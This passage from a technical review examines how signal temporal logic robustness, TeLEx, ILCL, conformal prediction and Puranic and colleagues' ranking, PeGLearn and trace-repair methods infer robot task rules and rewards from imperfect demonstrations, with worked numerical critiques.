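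Chou and colleagues suggest estimating δ from repeated demonstrations. That can help if a person's route varies, but not if they take the same unnecessary detour every time. An estimate based on the spread of the costs would then show no waste.

A learner can reduce this error by modelling habit. Suppose one person in ten picks a permitted route at random and then always sticks to it, while everyone else follows the Boltzmann form with β = 1. The first detour now favours the drying rule by 17 to 1 instead of 49 to 1. After five identical detours by the same person, the odds are still only about 16 to 1, because repetition no longer counts as independent evidence. Demonstrations from several people are therefore much stronger evidence than the same number from one person.

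Caution is harder to distinguish from a rule, because a cautious person may be efficient by a different measure. If that measure includes the risk of slipping, the 10-step route may be the best way to recharge. Chou and colleagues' method can infer some unknown weights in the cost function along with the formula, but a large penalty for entering the corridor and a rule against entering it may explain the same run equally well. A person who merely dislikes the corridor should use it once the detour is long enough, while a person who must dry off first should keep taking the detour. A teacher can test this by moving the drying tile further away and asking for another demonstration.

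## Can signal temporal logic robustness serve as a likelihood?

The cost of a route measures how efficiently someone does a task, but not by what margin they satisfy its rules. One robot may pass two metres from the lava and another five centimetres, and both satisfy "avoid lava". Signal temporal logic (STL) can distinguish these runs because it applies to real-valued signals. Each formula has a robustness, a number that measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates it. Treating high robustness as high probability without a normaliser favours the weakest formula available.

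### Measuring the margin

In STL, inequalities such as "distance from lava ≥ 0.2 m" replace true-or-false propositions, and temporal operators carry time intervals. G[0,4] means "throughout the next four seconds", and F[0,4] means "at some moment in the next four seconds". The robustness of a formula follows from the robustness of its parts:

- For an inequality x ≥ c, it is the margin x − c at that moment. For x ≤ c, it is c − x.
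- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" takes the maximum.
- "Always" takes the minimum over its time interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum.
- For "φ until ψ", each moment in the interval gets the smaller of two numbers, ψ's robustness at that moment and φ's lowest robustness before it. The result is the maximum over all these moments.

Suppose a robot heading for a charger records these distances:

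| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from lava (metres) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Distance from charger (metres) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The task is G[0,4](lava ≥ 0.2) ∧ F[0,4](charger ≤ 0.5). The margins for the lava rule are 1.0, 0.6, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and "always" takes the smallest, 0.1. The margins for the charger rule are −3.5, −2.5, −1.4, −0.3 and 0.3, and "eventually" takes the largest, 0.3. The formula's robustness is the smaller of these two values, 0.1. If the robot had to reach the charger within three seconds, the robustness would be −0.3.

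*Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) describes two basic properties of this number. The signal satisfies the formula if the number is positive and violates it if the number is negative. The size of the number is a safety margin, so if every distance in the table changed by less than 0.1 metres, the run would still satisfy the task.

### Why the normaliser matters

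The natural way to turn robustness into a likelihood is an exponential. If ρ(φ, ξ) is the robustness of formula φ on trace ξ, and w(ξ) is the product of the transition probabilities along the trace, then

P(ξ | φ) = w(ξ) · exp(β · ρ(φ, ξ)) / Z(φ).

The normaliser Z(φ) is the sum of w(ξ′) · exp(β · ρ(φ, ξ′)) over every possible trace ξ′. The resulting likelihood is a maximum-entropy model that matches the demonstrator's average robustness instead of the success rate, and β is the multiplier that enforces the match.

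Computing Z requires a model of the world and a sum over all possible trajectories, but leaving it out biases the ranking toward looser formulas. The robustness of "A and B" is the minimum of the robustness of A and that of B, so exp(β · ρ) alone never ranks "A and B" above A, however many demonstrations satisfy both. The formula "true" has infinite robustness by convention, so it always ranks first.

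Suppose there are three equally likely behaviours, β is 1, and the demonstrator shows the first behaviour:

| | A | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness of the three behaviours | 1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, −1 |
| Raw score of the first behaviour | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Sum of all three raw scores | 5.80 | 3.45 |
| Likelihood of the first behaviour | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The raw scores are equal, but normalising them restores the size principle. The demonstration becomes 1.68 times as likely under the stricter formula as under A, and five such demonstrations become about 13 times as likely. As β grows, the factor for one demonstration approaches 2, because A permits twice as many behaviours.

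Every robustness value in this example is 1 or −1, so only its sign matters. In general, replacing robustness with its sign gives satisfying traces a weight of w(ξ) · e^β and violating ones w(ξ) · e^(−β). This is the all-or-nothing maximum-entropy model with λ = 2β. The demonstrator's odds of success are e^(2β) times those of a random agent.

With β at 1, the implied competence is 0.94 for A but only 0.79 for "A and B". A learner that fixes β therefore assumes that people fail more often at stricter tasks. If the learner instead fixed competence at 0.94 for both formulas, one demonstration would favour the stricter formula by a factor of exactly 2.

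### A threshold that cancels out

If we normalise the full robustness, we cannot infer the threshold c in "always stay at least c metres from the lava" from any number of demonstrations. The robustness of this formula is the closest distance to the lava minus c, so changing c shifts the robustness of every trace by the same amount, and the shift cancels when we divide by Z.

Suppose three equally likely behaviours come within 3, 2 and 1 metres of the lava, and β is 1 per metre. The first behaviour has a likelihood of 0.67 whether the limit is 0.5 or 2.5 metres, although the 2.5-metre limit forbids the other two. Rules with both an upper and a lower bound have a similar problem. The learner can infer the middle of a band from runs that stay within it, but not its width.

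The solution is to bound robustness. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021), which ranks demonstrations under user-supplied formulas, suggests doing this with a piecewise-linear function or with tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The bound is meant to put different formulas on similar scales, but it also makes the likelihood depend on thresholds again. With tanh, the first behaviour has a likelihood of 0.40 under the loose limit and 0.61 under the tight one.

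### What does β measure?

In the all-or-nothing model, λ depends on how often the demonstrator succeeds compared with a random agent. In the robustness model, β also depends on how much the demonstrator prefers a wide margin. A driver who always cruises at 49 km/h under a limit of 50 complies with the rule, but the model assigns higher probability to slower driving. A β fitted to this driver might therefore be close to zero, the same as for someone who ignores the limit. Capping robustness slightly above zero would favor compliance without favoring extra caution.

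The value of β also depends on units. If β is 1 per metre, each extra metre of margin makes a run e times as likely. If someone records the same distances in centimetres and leaves β at 1, each extra metre makes it e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. Rescaling β fixes this for a single quantity, but not for a formula that combines several. Suppose a run stays at least 0.3 metres from the lava and 0.5 metres per second below the speed limit. The robustness of the combined formula is the smaller margin, which is the 0.3 from the lava rule. If distance is in centimetres, the lava margin becomes 30 and the smaller margin is the 0.5 from the speed rule. A modeller has to decide how many centimetres count as much as one metre per second, and the decision can change which formula is inferred.

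Taking a minimum also discards most of the run. In the worked trace, only the reading at two seconds affects the result. A run that strays 10 centimetres too close to the lava for an instant gets the same robustness as one that stays 10 centimetres too close throughout, and one faulty sensor reading can make a good run look like a violation. (The violation cost of Kasenberg and Scheutz, which counts the steps one would have to delete, has the opposite bias and ignores how serious each violation is.)

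One alternative is to average the margins over time, but large margins at some times can then offset a violation at another. With a lava limit of 0.4 metres, the worked trace violates the rule at two seconds, yet its average margin is 0.36.

Another is the log-sum-exp, which *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as a smooth approximation to the maximum. The matching approximation to the minimum of x₁, …, xₙ is

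−(1/k) · ln Σ exp(−k · xᵢ).

The smooth minimum depends on every reading, which also helps gradient-based search. With k = 10, it gives 0.094 for the lava rule in the worked trace, close to the exact 0.1. But for a run that stays exactly 0.1 metres inside the limit at all five moments, it gives −0.06, which counts as a violation. The error is at most ln(n)/k for n readings, so a larger k reduces it, but also makes the result depend almost entirely on the lowest reading again.

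When actions have random outcomes, the exponential form again treats luck as something the demonstrator chose. The causal recursion would correct this if it used β · ρ as the value at the end of a run, but the program would have to keep track of the lowest and highest margins so far. These are real numbers, so a machine with finitely many memory states can only store them rounded.

### TeLEx and the tightest bound

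*TeLEx* (Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2017) addresses the preference for weak formulas without a normaliser. Its program takes good runs and a template, which is a formula with some thresholds and time bounds left blank. It fills in the blanks so that every run satisfies the formula by a narrow margin.

They illustrate the problem with a car that slows from 14 to 8 within six seconds of starting a turn. The template requires the speed to fall to α or below within those six seconds. At the start of the turn, the robustness is 0 for α = 8, 2 for α = 10 and 992 for α = 1,000. Maximising robustness would therefore choose the least informative bound.

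Minimising the absolute value of the robustness would favour a tight bound, but it treats a narrow violation as equal to a narrow success. Its sharp corner at zero also hampers gradient methods. TeLEx instead replaces the margin r of each inequality with a smooth score:

1 / (r + e^(−kr)) − e^(−r).

With k = 10, the score is −0.72 at a margin of −0.1 and 0 at a margin of 0. It peaks at 2.24 at a margin of about 0.24, then falls to 0.63 at a margin of 1 and 0.19 at a margin of 5. Raising k moves the peak closer to a margin of 0. Further factors favour long intervals for "always" and short ones for "eventually".

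The smoothness makes a faster, gradient-based search possible. On an artificial signal with up to 24 unknown bounds, this search was 30 to 100 times as fast as a search without gradients. The search without gradients did not finish within an hour when there were more than 18 unknowns. The bounds were tight, with a robustness between 0.02 and 0.12.

Tightness still scores a formula rather than assigning a probability to the demonstrations, which matters when data are scarce. From a 221-second recording of one car, TeLEx inferred that the speed stays at or below 22.01 whenever the steering angle exceeds 0.2 in either direction. The recording has more than 13,000 samples, but they all come from a single drive, so the bound is hardly more than the highest speed this driver reached in a turn.

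A likelihood would show how much to trust such a bound. Suppose each run's top speed is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the true limit, and all limits are equally likely beforehand. After five runs, there is a 68 percent chance that the true limit is more than 10 percent above the highest speed seen, but after 50 runs the chance is below 1 percent. TeLEx would return nearly the same bound in both cases if the highest speed were the same. TeLEx also has no violation penalty, so a single reckless run that fits the template raises the bound.

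The scores of different formulas also can't be compared with much confidence. Five rules that Jha and colleagues learned from the driving data had tightness scores between 0.067 and 0.727, although each had a robustness of 0.005 or less. One likely reason is that "always" takes the minimum of a score that also falls when the margin is large, so the moment furthest from the bound can determine the result. "And" also still takes a minimum, so adding a clause can never raise the score. The method can choose the numbers in a template but gives no reason to prefer a template with more clauses.

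The choice of template can matter more than the parameter values fitted to it. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) used TeLEx, which required hand-written templates, on 20 paths through a corridor, ten on each side of an obstacle. It tried bounds on one coordinate, then a box, then two boxes with a learned switching time. Even the tightest single box around paths on both sides of an obstacle contains part of it, so avoiding the obstacle would require a template with "or". A 2019 extension of TeLEx also learns the formula's structure, by building larger formulas from smaller ones.

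### A probability, but for a known formula

Kyriakis, Deshmukh and Bogdan (2022), in *Learning from Demonstrations under Stochastic Temporal Logic Constraints*, define a probability for behaviour. They look for the policy with the highest causal entropy that matches the demonstrations' average features and satisfies a given formula. The formula's inequalities limit probabilities. For instance, one rule requires the chance of being within one cell of a hole to be at most 10 percent at every step.

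The policy assigns a probability to every trace, including the demonstrations. But the user supplies the formula, so the method infers how to behave under that formula, not which formula the demonstrator followed. A learner could in principle repeat the calculation for each candidate formula and compare the probabilities of the demonstrated actions, but each candidate would need its own optimisation, with extra binary variables for every "or", "eventually" and "until".

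On a five-by-five grid, a policy that only matched the demonstrations had a robustness of −0.44 for the hole rule and −0.25 for a rule about visiting another cell. Policies trained under just one of these rules reached 1.98 for the hole rule and 1.44 for the other. This supports the claim that imitation alone may not satisfy a rule, but the size of the numbers is harder to interpret. For the policy trained under both rules, Kyriakis and colleagues report a robustness of 0.15 for the first rule, 0.28 for the second and 1.07 for their conjunction. If the robustness of a conjunction is the minimum of the two rules' values, it cannot exceed 0.15 here, so the table either uses another definition or contains a mistake.

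### Rejecting the learner's own runs

*ILCL* (Inverse Logic-Constraint Learning; Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) needs neither a template nor bad demonstrations. It uses truncated linear temporal logic, which has real-valued inequalities and robustness but no time intervals. The learner is given the task reward and must infer the constraint that the demonstrators obeyed while pursuing it.

The method alternates between training a robot to maximize reward under the current formula and using a genetic algorithm to find a new formula. Every demonstration must satisfy the new formula, and as many of the robot's past runs as possible should violate it. If the robot takes a shortcut that no demonstrator took, the next formula will probably forbid it. Chou and colleagues' planner finds counterexamples in a similar way, but their cost bound justifies treating them as violations, whereas the only justification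 here is that the demonstrators presumably wanted the reward too.

A formula's fitness is the fraction of the robot's runs that violate it, or zero if any demonstration violates it, with a deduction for long formulas. The method is therefore as brittle as a consistency check, since one faulty demonstration can give the correct formula a zero. This fitness too is a score, not a likelihood, and it uses only the sign of the robustness. The size of the robustness affects the robot's training, where larger violations are penalized more, up to a limit.

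Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with flawless demonstrations, 20 for each of two navigation tasks and 100 each for wiping a surface and inserting a peg. In new environments, the method broke the true rule less often than five rival methods, nearly all of which broke it in more than 85 percent of runs. Its violation rate on the peg task was still 63 percent.

Part of that failure came from the robot's training, in which it sometimes learned to violate the constraint to gain reward. To test the formulas separately from the training, the researchers took one learned formula per task and checked 1,000 runs that satisfied it. Across the four tasks, 1.3, 18.5, 0 and 11.2 percent of these runs violated the true rule. The rate was highest for the task of visiting red, green and blue regions in that order, because the learned formula accepts any run that starts in the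 red region, even if the robot never visits the other two.

### A guarantee about labels

In *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) work with runs labelled as successes or failures. They point out that robustness has no natural conversion into a probability, because the data show only which sign it should have. They use conformal prediction, which can attach a statistical guarantee to any classifier, instead of modelling the demonstrator.

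For a new run X, the program returns a set C(X) that contains one label, both or neither. If Y is the correct label and α is the error rate that the user will tolerate, the guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee requires calibration runs, which are labelled runs that were not used to learn the formula. These and the new run must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent runs from one demonstrator in one setting meet this condition. The guarantee can fail if the new run comes from a different person or room.

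The program first uses some calibration runs to measure a margin m, the smallest distance between robustness and zero among correctly classified runs. It then scores how badly each remaining run fits its label. The score is 0 if the robustness is on the correct side of zero by at least m, 1 if it is closer to zero than m, and a large number M if it is on the wrong side by more than m. Multiplying all robustness values by the same constant, as a uniform change of units would, doesn't change these scores, but rescaling only one of several inequalities can.

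Suppose 99 calibration runs have 95 scores of 0, three of 1 and one of M, and a new run satisfies the formula by a wide margin. If its label were "failure", its score would be M. Only one calibration run has a score that high, so the p-value for this label is (1 + 1)/100, or 0.02. The p-value for "success" is 1. The set contains every label whose p-value exceeds α, so at α = 0.05 it contains only "success". At α = 0.01 it contains both labels, so it must include the true one but doesn't show which one that is.

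Li and colleagues build a smooth version of this procedure into training, so that the program learns formulas that produce single-label sets. They used 2,000 simulated robot runs for each of two tasks. On the task of putting a block in a basket, the learned formula misclassified 0.5 percent of the 400 test runs (about two), compared with 1.25 percent (about five) for the same network without conformal training. On a harder task with two blocks, the error rates were 2.2 and 5.4 percent.

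The guarantee applies to the label of the next run, not to whether the formula correctly describes the task. A formula unrelated to the task would also have valid coverage, because its prediction sets would contain both labels more often. In the harder task, the robot had to place block A in the basket and then block B. The learned formula requires block A to stay inside a box from step 24 to step 38 and has no condition on block B. Li and colleagues consider this a welcome simplification, since block A's position is enough to classify nearly every run. That is reasonable for a classifier, but a robot that used the formula as its task could satisfy it without placing block B in the basket.

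## How are demonstrations of uneven quality ranked and used?

A person who already knows the rules of a task can write the STL formulas directly, and a robot can then use demonstrations to learn how to follow them. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis have developed this approach since 2021. Their methods grade each demonstration by its robustness on each formula. The program uses these grades to infer a reward and, in later versions, the relative weights of the rules, but it never infers a formula. The methods are meant for learning from a handful of demonstrations when some are clumsy or break the rules.

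### Grading a run on three rules

In the first method, Puranic and colleagues divide the rules into hard and soft ones. Hard rules usually begin with "always" and cover safety. Soft rules cover performance and may conflict with each other. For example, a robot on a grid might have to avoid lava (hard), recharge (soft) and do so quickly (soft).

The user arranges the rules in a graph, with arrows from each rule to the rules that depend on it. A rule's weight is the number of rules minus the number that come before it in the graph. If recharging depends on avoiding lava, and speed depends on both, the weights are 3, 2 and 1. A softmax turns these into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, making each new weight proportional to the exponential of the old one. A run's total is the weighted sum of its robustness on the three rules.

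The table gives invented scores for three runs, with robustness bounded between −1 and 1.

| Run | Avoid lava | Recharge | Be quick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharges, but passes close to the lava | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Recharges after crossing the lava | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.17 |
| Stays far from the lava and never recharges | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.37 |

The program next assigns rewards to the tiles that each run visited. In a good run of L steps, step l receives l/L of the total, so the reward rises towards the end and draws the robot along the path. In a bad run, the tiles where the robot broke a hard rule receive the total, which is normally negative. The other tiles receive nothing, so the harmless part of the run isn't penalised.

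A good run is defined as one that satisfies every rule, and a bad run as one that violates a hard rule. A safe but unfinished run, such as one that never reaches the charger, is therefore neither, but the pseudocode treats it as good because it checks only the hard rules.

To combine the runs, the program sorts them by total, multiplies each run's rewards by its rank (1 for the worst) and adds the results. In the example, the unfinished run ranks highest, so the tile where it stopped gets 3 · 0.37 = 1.1, while the charger gets 2 · 0.21 = 0.4. The robot would learn to go where the demonstrator gave up. Nothing in the method prevents this, but it doesn't always happen. Puranic and colleagues included an unfinished run on several grids, and their robot still learned to reach the goal.

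Multiplying by rank can also reverse the order of two bad runs, so that the milder violation receives the larger penalty. For example, runs with totals of −0.3 and −0.2 have ranks 1 and 2, so their penalties become −0.3 and −0.4.

Finally, the robot learns a policy by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, with two changes. An attempt ends as soon as it violates a hard rule, and each step earns a bonus equal to the attempt's robustness so far on the hard rules. Puranic and colleagues compare this bonus to potential-based reward shaping, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged. But that guarantee is for bonuses based on the change in a score from one step to the next. This method adds the whole score at every step, so a robot far from the lava could gain by delaying reaching the goal.

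### Three demonstrations against seventy

Puranic and colleagues compared the method with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations alone. They used random grids, FrozenLake (a grid of ice with holes) and Mountain Car, in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill. The table shows how many demonstrations each method used.

| Environment | Maximum causal entropy | Ranking with STL |
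|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 70 | 3 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 150 | 5 |
| FrozenLake, 4 × 4 | 150 | 4 |
| FrozenLake, 8 × 8 | 800 | 5 |
| Mountain Car | 10–20 | 2–3 |

The competing method received only optimal demonstrations, while the STL method also received flawed ones. On a grid with two goals to visit, the competing method could not learn a suitable reward even from 300 demonstrations. The STL method handled this task by learning a policy for each leg, trying the goals in both orders, and keeping the better order. With k goals, it would have to try k! orders unless the user specified one.

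These numbers mostly measure how much the formulas help. The STL method's formulas included the locations of the goal and the obstacles, which the competing method had to infer from behaviour. The time limit for "be quick" came from a breadth-first search for the shortest path from start to goal. On a small grid, a similar search that avoids the obstacles would solve the task without any demonstrations.

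Puranic (2024), in *Sample-efficient and robust neurosymbolic learning from demonstrations*, replies that computing a policy directly from formulas generally takes a lot of computation, and that demonstrations reduce the amount needed. This argument is good when applied to robot arms, but the grid experiments don't test it.

### Slips and continuous motion

In the same thesis, Puranic extends the method to actions with random outcomes. The extension divides a run's total by the probability that the recorded actions would lead to the recorded states. This is meant to make the rewards larger in an unpredictable world, giving the robot a stronger reason to stay on the demonstrated path. Tiles that the robot could reach by slipping off the path get a smaller share.

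This correction favours long runs. If each move goes as intended with probability 0.8, the program multiplies the total of a 10-state run by about 7 and that of a 20-state run by about 69. Given two good runs of these lengths with equal totals, the slower one would get about nine times the reward.

On a 5 × 5 grid with this slip rate, a policy learned from four demonstrations reached the goal in about 81 percent of 100 trials. Maximum causal entropy needed around 300 demonstrations under the same conditions.

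In continuous motion, the demonstrator's exact position rarely recurs, so the program spreads each reward over nearby points and trains a neural network to predict rewards at the remaining points. Puranic tested this on eight drives around a pothole, two of which broke a hard rule. The predicted rewards matched the map closely. However, the network's inputs included a label for each location, such as "obstacle" or "goal", so the match is weak evidence that the network could generalise from the drives alone.

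### Which rule matters most?

Arranging the rules by hand is impractical when there are many. *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2022) therefore infers the graph from the demonstrations, using an algorithm called PeGLearn.

For each run, PeGLearn draws an arrow from any rule with a higher score to any rule with a lower one, and labels it with the difference. It ignores differences below a small threshold. It then averages the arrows over all runs and subtracts opposing arrows from each other. Suppose two runs have these scores:

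| | Avoid lava | Recharge | Be quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Run 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

PeGLearn ranks rules by how well the demonstrations satisfy them on average. For example, if run 1 has an arrow of 0.3 from "avoid lava" to "recharge" and run 2 has an arrow of 0.2 in the opposite direction, averaging and subtracting leaves an arrow of 0.05 from "avoid lava" to "recharge". Apart from the effect of the threshold, the remaining arrow always equals the difference between the two rules' average satisfaction scores.

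The margin by which a run satisfies a rule is a questionable measure of the rule's importance, because some rules are easy to satisfy. If a robot works in the middle of a large hall, every run will satisfy "stay inside the hall" by a wide margin, and the rule may rank first although the demonstrators paid no attention to it. The maximum-entropy likelihoods avoid this mistake by comparing the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random, but PeGLearn has no such comparison. Puranic and colleagues assume that the scores reflect what the demonstrators intended.

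The paper also proves that if one run scores at least as high as another on every rule, its total will be at least as high. This holds for any non-negative weights, so it doesn't show that PeGLearn finds the right ones.

Puranic reports a test of policies learned with these weights on a simulated industrial robot that had to reach a goal among three obstacles, with a new layout each time. Half of the 30 demonstrations failed. Depending on the learning algorithm, the policies succeeded in 79 or 90 percent of trials, compared with 81 and 93 percent for policies trained with a reward that an expert had designed. The inferred reward was thus nearly as good as the expert's, but the test doesn't compare PeGLearn's weights with alternatives such as equal weights.

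A user study tested the ranking of rules more directly. Participants watched simulated highway driving and judged how important it was to keep to the lane centre, respect the speed limit and keep a safe distance. Across 146 usable responses, PeGLearn's ordering differed from the participant's in 47.5 percent of positions on average, compared with 66 percent for a random ordering and 72 percent for a rival method based on clustering. PeGLearn clearly did better than chance, but the 2022 abstract is wrong to call the result a match when almost half of the positions differed.

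PeGLearn can also use human ratings when a rule is hard to write in STL. Puranic applied it to ratings of eight surgeons tying knots with a surgical robot, on criteria such as respect for tissue and fluent motion. Overall performance came above respect for tissue in the experts' graph, but not in the intermediate surgeons' graph. Puranic suggests that experts emphasize overall performance more because they often operate several times in a row. But a rating measures how well a surgeon did on a criterion, and a surgeon can do poorly on something they consider essential.

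### Replacing demonstrations with better runs

All of these methods keep the reward fixed once they have inferred it, so poor demonstrations can limit what the robot learns. In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023), the robot's own runs can replace worse demonstrations.

They score each run by its performance-graph advantage:

(sum of the run's scores on all rules) − λ · (sum of the differences between every pair of scores).

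The second part favours balanced scores. Scores of 3, 0 and 1 and scores of 2, 1 and 1 have the same sum, but their pairwise differences add up to 6 and 2 respectively. With λ = 0.3, the advantages are 2.2 and 3.4, so the more balanced run ranks higher.

If λ is too large, the formula can penalise an improvement. For example, three rules that each score 1 give an advantage of 3. Raising one score to 2 adds 1 to the sum of the scores but 2 to the sum of their differences, so the advantage falls whenever λ exceeds 0.5. The thesis lists values between 0.3 and 0.9 for the robot tasks. With only two rules, any λ below 1 avoids the penalty.

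The program starts with a store of demonstrations. PeGLearn infers a reward from the store, the robot trains on that reward, and the program collects new runs from the trained policy. If the new runs have a higher average advantage than the store, the program pools old and new runs and keeps those above the store's old average. Suppose the store has advantages of 1, 2 and 3, and the new runs have 2, 3 and 4. The program keeps the runs with 3, 3 and 4, which raises the average from 2 to 3.3. PeGLearn then infers a new reward from these runs, and the cycle repeats. Most of the experiments used a simpler version in which the new runs replace the old ones entirely.

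Puranic and colleagues argue that this procedure improves the policy in each cycle until the store stops changing, under three conditions:

- The formulas accurately represent the task.
- The task is possible, and at least one demonstration satisfies every formula, though it doesn't have to do so well.
- The robot keeps exploring and covers most of the environment.

Puranic and colleagues prove only that the average advantage of the stored runs rises at every update, which follows almost directly from the update rule. This doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on the new reward will be better, and a few lucky runs can trigger an update. They acknowledge that the robot may never reach the maximum score, for example because two rules conflict.

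The experiments provide better evidence that the robots improved on their demonstrators, at least in how often they completed the task. With five demonstrations per task, simulated robot arms reached a target position or a surgical needle in over 99 percent of trials. An arm placed a cube correctly in 96 percent of test trials after four successful demonstrations and one failure. Another opened a door in all 100 test trials, although only three of its five demonstrations had succeeded.

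The reduction in demonstrations is less certain. Puranic and colleagues list rival methods that needed between 16 and 100 demonstrations for the same tasks, but one method listed at 16 could also learn to open the door from four demonstrations, though its training was less stable. The demonstrations came from agents trained on a reward an expert wrote, and the cube task took ten million steps of simulated practice. The method is therefore most useful when demonstrations are scarce and simulation is easy to run.

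In the cube task, the arm lifted the cube when the target was above the table but pushed it when the target was on the surface. Puranic and colleagues present this as a possible example of acceptable behaviour that nobody had demonstrated. The formulas covered only the cube's final position and the time taken, so pushing was allowed. For an object that shouldn't be pushed, such as a full cup, someone would have had to add a rule against pushing.

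### Repairing a run before learning from it

Another option is to correct the flawed demonstrations. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (Puranic, Baras and colleagues, 2026) does this with temporal behavior trees, which combine STL formulas into larger tasks. A tree can require subtasks in sequence, at least two out of three subtasks, or any one of several alternatives.

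The repair tool comes from *Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schirmer, Schitz and colleagues, 2025). Given a run that violates the tree, it looks for the closest run that satisfies the tree and that the robot could physically perform, according to a simplified model of its motion. In one example, a drone landing on a ship must hold a position diagonally behind the ship for five seconds before it moves over the landing point. The drone was slightly out of position in the recorded flight, so the repair moves only that part of the path.

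The result depends on the measure of closeness. The 2026 method uses total distance, so moving one point by 3 metres is a larger repair than moving six points by 40 centimetres each, which totals 2.4 metres. If the measure were the number of points changed, moving the single point would be the smaller repair.

An exact repair is slow because it requires deciding when each subtask happens and which alternative to satisfy. For a landing with 1,014 recorded steps, the exact method took over 2,000 seconds, while a version that repairs one segment at a time took less than 30 seconds. A still faster version makes these decisions greedily, using robustness to pick the most promising option. It repaired a run of more than 25,000 steps in under ten minutes, but it may miss the smallest repair.

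A repaired run always has the same number of steps as the original, so if a demonstrator stopped too far from the charger to reach it in the recorded time, no repair exists.

Puranic and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task and repaired each faulty one in under three seconds. They don't report how many needed repair or how far the repairs moved them. The robot then gets a bonus for moving closer to any position in the repaired demonstrations, and a penalty for straying too far from all of them. Unlike the bonus in the 2021 method, this bonus depends on the change between steps, so it can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

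On a 10 × 10 grid, the robot learned faster than one that received only a sparse reward. In a continuous task with randomly placed obstacles, a single robot always reached its goal, as did one trained on an expert's reward, and the two hit or crossed obstacles at similar rates. With two robots, both methods again succeeded every time, and the new method's obstacle cost was 47 percent lower.

The repairs may not explain this large reduction. The new method also rewards the robot directly for satisfying the tree, which the expert's reward does not, and Puranic and colleagues didn't test the same method with unrepaired demonstrations. They also point out that a repaired position from one layout may conflict with another layout, because the obstacles move. A bonus that ignores the current layout could lead the robot towards an obstacle.

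### When the supplied rules are wrong

All of these methods depend on the supplied formulas. Suppose the user of the recharging robot lists "avoid lava", "recharge" and "be quick" but forgets the drying rule. One demonstrator gets wet, dries off and then recharges. Another recharges while wet and finishes sooner. If the runs are otherwise equal, the faster one gets the higher total and rank 2, so its path receives about twice the reward, even though the slower run is better because it followed the drying rule.

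Puranic's thesis assumes that the formulas are accurate and accepts that, if they don't match the task, the robot will learn to satisfy the formulas instead. The requirement that at least one demonstration satisfy all the formulas offers some protection, because if none does, the user may have written a rule that is too strict. This check can't reveal a missing rule, since removing a rule never makes a demonstration fail.

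Puranic and colleagues reply more broadly that partial formulas are enough, because the demonstrations supply the rest. That works when the missing part doesn't affect the ranking, such as a choice between two equally fast routes, but in the drying example it does.

Even experts can write a formula that doesn't mean what they intended. In the grid experiments, the printed rule for speed is F[0,T](t ≤ T_goal), where T_goal is the time limit. If t is the current time, the first moment of any run satisfies this rule, so every run gets the same score. Puranic reports that the scores in the driving test, which used a rule of the same form, separated slow drives from fast ones, so the program presumably used the arrival time for t. But a user who copied the printed rule could remove speed from the ranking without noticing.

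For future work, Puranic proposes inferring formulas from spoken or written instructions together with demonstrations, and the 2026 paper proposes handling trees that are partly unknown or inferred from data. Either would require a way to judge candidate formulas against what people did. That would mean keeping the original runs, because a repaired run satisfies the supplied tree by construction and so cannot be evidence against it.

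## Which errors does each model allow for?

When a demonstration breaks a candidate formula, either the formula is wrong or something went wrong with the demonstration. A learner can weigh these explanations only if its model includes the error in question. Suppose a recording shows the robot leaving the water and driving straight to a charger, which breaks the drying rule. Several errors could have produced it:

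- **Bad luck:** the wind pushed the robot onto the charger on its way to a drying tile.
- **A random wrong action:** the demonstrator meant to go west and pressed "north".
- **A whole-run failure:** the demonstrator was distracted and never really attempted the task.
- **Faulty recording:** the robot did dry off, but the colour sensor missed the brown tile.
- **A persistent habit or misunderstanding:** the demonstrator believes that a wet robot may recharge, and does the same in every run.

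Two more errors can mislead a learner even when the run satisfies the true formula. The run may take a long detour that no rule requires, or a judge may give it the wrong label.

The table shows which quantity in each likelihood accounts for each error. The cost temperature is 1/β in the Boltzmann cost model, and the robustness scale is the β that multiplies STL robustness. "No penalty" means the model treats a run with that error as normal.

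| Error | Maximum entropy | Maximum causal entropy | Clause count or flat | Boltzmann cost | STL robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | Competence | Transition probabilities | Violation penalty | Cost temperature, if the run still succeeds | Robustness scale |
| Random wrong action | Competence, if the run fails | Rationality coefficient | Violation penalty, if the run fails | Cost temperature, if the run still succeeds | Robustness scale |
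| Whole-run failure | Competence | Rationality coefficient | Violation penalty | Absent | Robustness scale |
| Wasteful but correct run | No penalty | Rationality coefficient, if the waste risks failure | No penalty | Cost temperature | No penalty |
| Wrong label | Absent | Absent | Violation penalty | Absent | Absent |
| Faulty recording | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Robustness scale, if the error is small |
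| Habit or misunderstanding | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

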